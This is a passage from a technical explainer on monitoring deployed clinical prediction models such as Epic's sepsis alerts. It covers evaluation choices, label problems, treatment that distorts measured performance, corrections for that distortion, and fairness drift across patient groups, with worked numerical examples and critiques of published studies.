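The 60% sensitivity overstates how well version 2 detects sepsis. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to 42%.

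### Counting hospital stays or predictions

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a team can evaluate the model once per hospital stay or once per prediction. For example, a patient might arrive at midnight, score above the threshold only from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. and develop sepsis at 6 p.m. If the team evaluates the whole stay, the model detected the case 16 hours early. If the team checks each prediction against whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the model produced eight false positives between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. and 16 false negatives between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m.

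The choice of what to count makes a large difference in real data. When Wong and colleagues counted individual predictions with a four-hour limit, the PPV at the four sites fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 flagged predictions to find a correct one. When any sepsis later in the stay counted, they would have had to evaluate four to eight.

The time limit had the same effect with version 1. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 encounters that began in two Houston emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). The PPV was 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and 31.4% for sepsis at any time in the encounter. But half of the true-positive alerts counted in the 31.4% came after sepsis had begun, too late to predict it.

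The widest gap comes from Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals that ran version 2 silently and without local tuning. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. The PPV was 14.5% by stay, or about six false alerts for every true one, and 4% by prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

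Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, their analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignored any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. The model had less time to raise a false alert about patients without sepsis, who stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

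The size of the drop at Tufts may not be typical. At the four sites in Wong and colleagues' study, the AUROC by prediction was still 0.75 to 0.86 with the four-hour limit. Local tuning could explain some of the difference, and so could the method. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. That average doesn't reflect whether a model gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis at Tufts began, than it does later.

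Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. Muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts in Wong and colleagues' simulation, but the PPV stayed low. At Tufts, the same rule cut the AUROC by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts triggered muting that suppressed alerts just before sepsis began. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore evaluate the alerts staff receive as well as the model's scores.

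A count by stay suits a decision that staff make once, such as adding a patient to a watch list, while a count by prediction is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond immediately. The monitoring plan should specify the unit, the time limit and the muting rule. Otherwise a new analyst could count differently and report a fall from 0.86 to 0.62 in a model that hasn't changed.

### Predictions made after clinicians suspect sepsis

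A correct sepsis prediction is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and evaluated version 1's predictions at three stages.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
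| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate blood tests, which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is. In 85% of septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already acted. Before any such order, its PPV was 5%, about the same as choosing patients at random, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

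Version 2 performs better. In Wong and colleagues' study, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when measured before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, only slightly lower than when measured before the formal onset of sepsis. Its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians appeared to recognise the illness.

The evidence from Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system that tested version 2 silently, is less clear. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports no loss of AUROC before orders for cultures or antibiotics under the sepsis definition the team had used to train the model. But before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The paper nonetheless concludes that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that fall.

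### Late, missing and substitute labels

Kopanitsa notes that labels for deployed models can take hours to months to arrive. This delay can distort the measurements. San Diego's definition of sepsis requires four days of antibiotics, so nobody admitted in the last four days of a month can have a positive label by the end of that month. If the monthly report counted those patients as free of sepsis, a true PPV of 20% would appear as about 17% in a 30-day month. The team can avoid this by leaving out recent patients until their labels have had time to arrive.

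Other labels are never recorded. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient with sepsis, that patient is recorded as not having it, and the measured sensitivity is too high. Treatment given because of an alert can also change labels.

Even with complete records, the choice of definition affects the result. Mass General Brigham scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis:

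| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis, of 198,494 encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a year could therefore record a jump in performance without touching the model.

Diagnosis codes are a convenient substitute, since hospitals already record them for billing. They don't show when an illness began, so the German researchers could not tell whether an alert had come before or after the onset of sepsis. The use of codes also changes with hospital policy. At one of the two hospitals, the recorded rate of delirium rose as staff made more effort to recognise it. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026)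 warns that discharge codes misclassify cases, and instead uses sepsis cases that a team of experts confirmed in real time.

The dispute over Epic's first version also involved billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

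For models that read scans, the radiologist's written report can serve as the label. It is usually available much sooner than a final diagnosis, but a radiologist who saw the model's output may have repeated its mistake. Software that extracts labels from the reports can also add errors.

Chart review, in which clinicians read a sample of records, is slower but can check the other labels. The sample needs careful design when the outcome is rare. Mass General Brigham confirmed its definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. If the team drew them from all encounters, only about one would have involved sepsis.

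PPV is much easier to estimate this way than sensitivity. In the example of 1,000 patients, a reviewer who read 100 charts of flagged patients would expect to find 20 with sepsis, enough for a rough estimate of the PPV. Among unflagged patients, only one in 180 has sepsis, so a reviewer who read 100 of their charts would more often than not find no missed cases. Finding ten would take about 1,800 charts. A hospital with little time for chart review might do better to search the records of unflagged patients who later had a positive blood culture or moved to intensive care, although it would miss cases without either sign.

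### How staff respond to alerts

Some useful measures need no labels. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) lists things to monitor, including the number of alerts, how often staff override them and how quickly staff respond.

Hospital-wide averages can hide differences in how many alerts staff in each ward must handle. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Emergency staff would therefore handle most of the alerts, and a ward with few alerts could lower the average even while emergency staff were overwhelmed. Counting alerts per patient per day for each ward avoids this problem.

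An override happens when a clinician dismisses an alert without taking the suggested action. A high override rate can result from false alerts as well as from staff ignoring the model. If the PPV is 13%, as at Michigan, a clinician with perfect judgement would dismiss 87% of the alerts. It is more worrying when staff dismiss alerts about patients who turn out to have sepsis, and the team can calculate how often this happens once the labels arrive.

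Response time matters because the warning may be short. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, describes a teaching hospital that tracked its sepsis alerts by location and found that staff responded to about 50% to 60% of them within 30 minutes. One of the people tracking the alerts attributed some of the shortfall to new staff arriving and moving around. At Emory, version 2 gave a median warning of 1.9 hours before sepsis began, so a 30-minute wait would use up about a quarter of that time.

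## When treatment changes the outcome the model predicted

Performance measures compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient, but a prediction can prompt treatment that changes the outcome. Suppose a nurse receives a sepsis alert and notifies a physician, who orders antibiotics immediately. The patient may then never develop the organ failure that the hospital's definition of sepsis requires. Because the record contains an alert but no sepsis, the monitoring team counts the alert as a false positive.

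The antibiotics in this case are a confounding medical intervention, meaning a treatment that is prompted by a prediction and makes it look wrong by preventing the predicted outcome. A model appears worse as its alerts prevent more events, so its success could push it below the San Diego team's threshold for retraining.

### Twenty prevented events

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, a model flags 100. Under the care the hospital gave before it had the model, 40 of the flagged patients would have had the predicted event. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of these 40 events. Among the 900 unflagged patients, 20 events occur.

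| | Without alerts | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among 900 unflagged patients | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% (40 of 60) | 50% (20 of 40) |
| Negative predictive value | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Sensitivity falls, although the model misses no more patients than before, because the 20 missed patients used to account for a third of all events and now account for half.

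Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome, stays the same because the alerts changed nothing for those patients. That would no longer be true if the absence of an alert reassured staff and they watched unflagged patients less closely.

AUROC can also fall when treatment works. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients and altered the records used to evaluate it. They relabelled some flagged, untreated patients as treated and erased some of the events among them, as if the treatment had worked. As the proportions of patients relabelled and events erased both approached 100%, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's scores did not change. It fell below 0.5 because most of the remaining events belonged to patients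 with low scores. No real treatment works every time, so 0.24 is an extreme case, but smaller distortions would be enough to mislead a monitoring team.

### Correcting the observed PPV

Ansari and colleagues derive a correction from the assumption that a model affects patients only through its alerts. The event rate without the model is then made up of two parts:

P(D without model) = P(D without model | A) × P(A) + P(D | not A) × P(not A).

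Here D is the event, and A means the model flagged the patient. The first term on the right contains the true PPV, the event rate flagged patients would have had without the alerts. The hospital can observe everything in the second term, because the alerts don't affect unflagged patients.

The remaining unknown is the event rate without the model. Ansari and colleagues write the causal effect of the model, CE(M), as the recorded event rate among all patients minus the rate that would have occurred without the model. Substituting this and rearranging gives

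true PPV = P(D|A) − CE(M) ÷ P(A).

In the example, the symbols have these values:

- P(D|A) is the recorded event rate among flagged patients, which is the observed PPV, or 0.20.
- P(A) is the share of patients flagged, or 0.10.
- CE(M) is the recorded event rate of 4% minus the 6% expected without the model, or −0.02.

The true PPV is therefore 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40, as in the table. The formula divides by P(A) because the fall of two percentage points across all patients occurred entirely within one tenth of them, which makes it a fall of 20 points in that group.

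The matching formula for sensitivity is

true sensitivity = 1 − P(D | not A) × P(not A) ÷ (P(D) − CE(M)).

The 20 missed events are 0.02 of all patients, and P(D) − CE(M) is 0.06, so the result is 1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.06), or 67%.

A hospital can't observe CE(M) directly because it never sees the same patients both with and without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment. For the periods before and after go-live, they multiply the average effect of treatment on the patients who received it by the share of patients treated, then subtract the earlier product from the later one. The hospital can count the patients it treated, but it has to estimate the treatment's effect. If treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 25 percentage points on average in both periods, and the share treated rises from 5% to 13%, CE(M) is (−0.25 × 0.13) − (−0.25 × 0.05) = −0.02.

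Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas by simulating a million patients and 100 clinicians who relied on the alerts to different degrees. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the relative bias was about 40% for observed sensitivity and about 65% for observed PPV. With a 65% bias, a true PPV of 40% would appear to be 14%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which another new test also prompted treatment.

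All of this evidence is simulated, since even the real deterioration model was evaluated against altered records. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient or encounter, so it can't yet be used for sepsis models that repeatedly rescore each patient.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital offers palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so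 the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. The new policy, which withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, leads to 20 more deaths within six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

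Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. A model is always self-fulfilling when staff treat only patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment harms nobody. A self-fulfilling model is also harmful if the new policy takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it, as in the radiotherapy example, or gives it to a group that it harms.

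With sepsis alerts, by contrast, staff treat the patients with the worst predictions. If the treatment helps everyone, the AUROC falls. These predictions can become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies only if the treatment hurts some patients.

A high AUROC before deployment does not protect against harm, because none of these conditions depends on it. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

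Retraining can make the harm worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such cases, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if ECMO had since improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out.

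### Withholding predictions from a random sample

The most direct remedy is to let the model score every patient but hide the scores of a small random sample of patients from clinicians. These patients receive the care they would have received without the model, so their outcomes give unbiased estimates of the model's PPV and sensitivity.

The strongest objection to hiding scores is ethical. Ansari and colleagues point out that once clinicians rely on a model, hiding its output may put patients at risk or deprive them of resources that others receive. In the worked example, estimating a PPV of 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 flagged patients whose alerts are hidden. Alerts would have prevented about 18 events among them. If the hospital hid one score in ten, it would need about 9,200 patients to find those 92. The objection is weakest just after go-live, when nobody yet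 knows whether the alerts help, so that is the best time to randomise which scores are hidden.

Some hospitals can randomise the treatment instead. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, used a trial of 1,518 patients discharged from Michigan Medicine. The hospital already telephoned some patients after discharge to prevent readmissions, and the trial assigned these calls at random. The ethics board classed the trial as quality improvement and waived consent. One aim was to find out whether Epic's readmission model predicted better than LACE, the simpler index the hospital was using.

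Readmissions among the patients who received no call gave a fair comparison, but this left out everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, the team needed more than 1,000 patients in the trial, 423 of whom had received no call. Chen and colleagues then reweighted the patients who did receive calls to resemble people who would or would not have been readmitted without one. With this method, 200 patients were enough. How far the method reduces the number of patients needed depends on how well the team can estimate the effect of the calls, which is harder with fewer patients.

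### Tracking patient outcomes

A hospital can also measure whether patients do better, regardless of how accurate the predictions are. This would show that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, because deaths within six months rose from 100 to 120 even though the AUROC improved.

The main difficulty is that outcomes change for many reasons unrelated to the model. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians don't trust the alerts or have no effective treatment to offer, while an improvement may be seasonal. Comparisons of outcomes before and after deployment are especially weak evidence. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of deployed models, reports that many studies rely on such comparisons and that only a handful of randomised trials exist.

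Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which some clinicians receive the model's predictions and others don't. These trials measure the effect of the whole system, including how staff respond. Balcarcel and colleagues also support them but warn that they can take years, by which time the patients, the treatments or the model may have changed. Trials are therefore better suited to deciding whether to keep a model than to monthly checks.

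Cheaper substitutes rely on their own assumptions. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients just above the treatment threshold with patients just below it, who have nearly the same risk but different recommendations. This comparison provides little information about patients with very high scores. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses an earlier trial of other models to set limits on what a new one could achieve. It assumes that correct predictions do no harm, which, according to the paper, may not hold if physicians act contrary to them. The radiotherapy example suggests that the assumption can also fail when a correct forecast of poor survival leads a doctor to withhold a useful treatment.

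### Adjusting for treatment

Another option is to add treatment to the model as an input, so that it predicts one risk with treatment and another without. But doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, so the model can predict a higher risk with treatment, as if the treatment had caused their illness.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk based on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medicine, PREDICT estimates a five-year risk of 15%. If a doctor enters that she doesn't take the medicine and changes nothing else, the estimate falls to 11%. Stopping the medicine would not lower her actual risk. The estimate is higher for people who take it because they are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which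 the model doesn't include.

Ansari and colleagues add that including treatment as a model input can make monitoring worse. If that input raises the predicted risk while the treatment itself lowers the real risk, the gap between prediction and outcome widens.

Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the untreated ones tend to be healthier. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that a version of PREDICT developed only on people not taking the medicine would still estimate the woman's risk at about 11%. The same bias arises when a monitoring team checks PPV only among flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat.

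Untreated patients can still help detect change. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose tracking the event rate among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. They prove that this is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second allows doctors to use information that the model lacks, provided that this biases the untreated group's event rate by the same amount over time. For example, if untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have always had the event 30% of the time, a rise to 45% suggests a real change, even though 30% was never the rate to expect if all patients with that predicted risk went untreated.

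The method works less well when clinicians trust the model too much. In simulations where they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, few high-risk patients remained to be monitored, and changes concentrated in that group took much longer to detect. When clinicians changed how they chose patients just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

Feng and colleagues also tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The procedure raised an alarm in late 2020 and placed the start of the change around May. They suggested several causes, including the pandemic's effect on who had surgery and a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs. A new drug policy, however, could also change which patients go untreated, which would break the conditions that make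 the method valid.

### Causal monitoring without randomisation

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues later compared six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts readmission (*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, 2023). They call the problem "interfering medical interventions" because, strictly speaking, the predictions don't confound anything. Each procedure checks one of three things using one of two sources of data, and raises an alarm when a running total crosses a limit.

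| What the procedure checks | Assumptions if treatment is randomised | Assumptions if clinicians choose the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and negative predictive value | Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment | The same, plus no unmeasured confounding |
| The same measures within chosen subgroups | Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment | The same, plus no unmeasured confounding |
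| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | None | No unmeasured confounding |

The first two checks use weights to make up for missing patients. If a certain kind of flagged patient has a 20% chance of going untreated, each one who goes untreated counts five times. This method fails when staff treat every flagged patient, because there are no untreated patients to count. Feng and colleagues note that this is more likely when the model is more accurate. When clinicians choose the treatment, the hospital must also study their choices for a while before monitoring can begin.

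In simulations, a naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, partly because the alerts had already lowered the observed PPV, but it was among the slowest in other situations. Of the procedures that corrected for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting change. Randomising treatment made little difference to this check's performance, so Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to use it on ordinary clinical data. However, its result is harder to explain to a hospital committee than a fall in PPV, and it may raise an alarm because of a small group of patients for whom the model was never well calibrated.

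Ansari and colleagues object that these procedures show whether performance has changed but not by how much. Their own formulas do give the size of the change. When used on ordinary clinical data, both approaches assume no unmeasured confounding, which means the records must contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. No analysis of the same records can test this assumption, because the missing information is not in them.

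In the worked example, the corrected PPV depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose doctors treated patients who looked unwell in ways the records don't show, so that the treatment seems to lower risk by 20 percentage points instead of 25. The corrected PPV would then be 36%, still much closer to the truth than the uncorrected 20%. But if the bias were as severe as in PREDICT and the treatment appeared to raise risk by four points, the formula would give about 17%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Taking the treatment's effect from a randomised trial would avoid most of this problem, provided the hospital's patients resembled those in the trial.

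### Interpreting a fall or a stable score

A fall in measured performance can mean that a model has become less accurate or that its users are preventing more of the outcomes it predicts. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) compared monthly readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to early 2022 with the number a model predicted. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have begun to decline in the final year. They say this could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model was becoming miscalibrated. Their data also missed patients readmitted to other hospitals, so a rise in those cases would have lowered the ratio too.

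Knowing how the hospital treated patients before the model can help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in their simple setting:

| Policy before the model | Patients treated with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Those with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
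| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

These readings hold only if nothing else changed, which is rare in a hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table for judging past deployments that nobody evaluated properly, but advise against relying on it for new models.

Successful treatment might partly explain the low AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. It can't be the whole explanation, because the first version also had a low AUROC at one health system where it ran silently, so clinicians couldn't see its scores and act on them to prevent sepsis.

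Stable calibration can be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then either treatment did not change or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. In the worked example, a PPV that stayed at 40% would mean the alerts had prevented nothing. The proof assumes that patients' underlying risks stay the same, so a hospital whose patients were becoming sicker could prevent many events and still record the same rate. The result also doesn't apply to a model that nobody uses to choose treatments, such as one that only compares hospitals' quality.

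The event rate among unflagged patients also helps show whether a fall in PPV reflects successful treatment or a worse model, because treatment prompted by alerts doesn't change these patients' outcomes. Suppose the recorded PPV falls from 40% to 20%. If the alerts prevented 20 events, the event rate among unflagged patients stays at 2.2%, and the hospital's records should show more treatment of flagged patients. If the model has instead started to miss 20 more of the 60 patients who will have the event, the rate among unflagged patients doubles to 4.4%. This check takes little extra work once the labels are in, but it can mislead if the event becomes more common overall or if staff neglect patients without an alert.

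## Bias that appears or grows after deployment

The checks described so far treat a hospital's patients as one population. But a model can become much worse for a small group of patients while its overall accuracy barely changes.

A fairness gap is the difference in a performance measure between two groups of patients. If a model flags 80% of the men with sepsis and 72% of the women, the gap in sensitivity is eight percentage points. Fairness drift is a change in a fairness gap over time. If the gap is eight points at deployment and the same three years later, there has been no fairness drift between those two dates.

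Bias in the training data can cause a gap. If a developer had few women's records, or records that understated how ill women were, the model may work worse for women from its first day. Fairness drift can also affect a model that worked equally well for women and men at go-live. Unequal access to care is a difference in the care patients receive, whether or not a model is used. Patients who can't reach a hospital don't appear in its records, so the fairness gap doesn't cover them, even when it is zero.

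Suppose a model makes predictions for 920 men and 80 women each month and is initially 80% accurate for both. Its accuracy then rises to 81% for men and falls to 68% for women.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Correct at go-live | 736 (80%) | 64 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Correct later | 745 (81%) | 54 (68%) | 799 (80%) |

The fairness gap has grown from zero to 13 points, but the model makes only one more error per 1,000 patients, which is too small a change to trigger an alarm under any sensible limit on overall accuracy.

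### Ten years of surgery in the Veterans Affairs system

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied fairness drift using records of 1,739,666 surgical cases from 2013 to 2023 at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former members of the armed forces. They trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Women made up 7.6% of the 2013 cases. The models' inputs followed those of an established surgical risk calculator and did not include race.

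The team then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever a detector found that calibration had worsened across all patients. This happened twice for death, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. The study was retrospective, so treatment prompted by the predictions can't explain the results.

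The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients, widening the gap. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap. Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy depended almost entirely on the other 98%. The gap therefore widened mostly because the model wrongly flagged more Black patients, rather than because it missed more cases of pneumonia. The harm would depend on how a hospital responded to the flag, since an unnecessary follow-up visit matters less than an unnecessary delay to surgery.

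Recalibration had different effects on other gaps:

| Gap | Unchanged model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Also widened |
| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Death, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
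| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, but wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

The last row shows why a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In the unchanged pneumonia model, calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration improved the predictions more for men than for women, which left a wider gap. A hospital that looked only at the gap would have chosen the model with the worse predictions.

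Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. In their discussion, they suggest that updating the pneumonia model reduced some of the drift in its accuracy gap between women and men, but their statistical test showed no such effect. The study is good evidence that gaps can change in either direction over ten years. It can't show how often this happens in other hospitals, or whether full retraining would have worked better than recalibration.

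A smaller study tested retraining and also found mixed effects. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) used data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. It compared patients whose caregivers had more education with those whose caregivers had less. With retraining on all past data, the sensitivity gap between these groups was 17 points instead of the 25 points without retraining, but the AUROC gap was 0.10 instead of 0.07.

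Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch of data consistently widened gaps between groups, but in their table the sensitivity gap between the sexes was 13 points with that method and 21 points without retraining. They divided each of four small datasets into six batches, so chance could explain many of the differences they report.

### Why fairness measures conflict

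At the start of the Veterans Affairs study, the pneumonia model was nine points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower for women. Pneumonia was rarer in women, and missed cases affect accuracy less when an outcome is rarer.

When outcome rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can have the same PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate in each. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but the formula applies to any yes-or-no prediction:

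false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity.

Here *p* is the share of the group with the outcome. Suppose sepsis affects 2.5% of one group and 5% of another, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 20% in both.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group with 2.5% sepsis | Group with 5% sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 20 of 25 | 40 of 50 |
| Other patients flagged | 80 of 975 | 160 of 950 |
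| False positive rate | 8.2% | 16.8% |

Patients without sepsis in the second group are twice as likely to receive a false alert as those in the first. If the hospital reduced the second group's false positive rate to 8.2% while keeping sensitivity at 80%, that group's PPV would rise to 34% and no longer match the first group's.

Calibration leads to a similar conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a model calibrated in both groups can give the two groups the same average score, both among patients with the outcome and among patients without it, only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the model predicts perfectly.

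A gap can also change because different patients arrive. Suppose a model wrongly flags 82 of 1,000 women without sepsis. A new clinic then sends the hospital another 1,000 low-risk women without sepsis, and the model flags none of them. The false positive rate for women falls from 8.2% to 4.1%, although the model has not changed. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses the same reasoning to argue that a group's false positive rate is a poor guide to how well its members fare.

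Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model would usually perform differently across groups whose health differs. They suggest weighting patients so that the groups become comparable. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for patients under 60 and 80% accurate for older patients, regardless of sex. If half the women but only a fifth of the men are under 60, its accuracy is 85% for women and 82% for men. Weighting the men to match the women's ages removes the gap. The team then knows to investigate the errors among older patients, who still receive worse predictions.

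A team that calculates AUROC separately for each group can miss a gap between groups. If a fault subtracted ten points from every woman's score, fewer women would reach the alert threshold, but the AUROC for women would stay the same because their ranking relative to one another would not change.

The choice of measure should therefore depend on which error does more harm. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue for comparing the share of sepsis cases missed at a fixed rate of alerts, because delayed treatment can be fatal. This seems a reasonable priority, but a team should also track false positives in case one group receives many more unnecessary antibiotics.

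The team should report each group's results as well as the difference between them. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction* warns that attempts to make algorithms fair often make predictions worse for the group that was well served and no better for the other. It proposes calculating net benefit within each group, which would reveal such a loss.

### Small groups and unreliable data

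The sample size for estimating sensitivity is the number of patients with the outcome. If a group has five such patients a month and the true sensitivity is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 5), or about 20 percentage points, so a monthly result of 40% or 100% would be unsurprising. Combining a year of data reduces the standard error to about six points, but a serious fall in sensitivity could then go unnoticed for months.

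*P-WIN deployment*, which describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit, reports a sensitivity of 83% for White patients and 57% for Black patients. The paper concludes that the model was fair across demographic groups because this 26-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The data do not support that conclusion, since they were too sparse to show whether sensitivity truly differed between the groups. The analysis also excluded groups with fewer than ten events.

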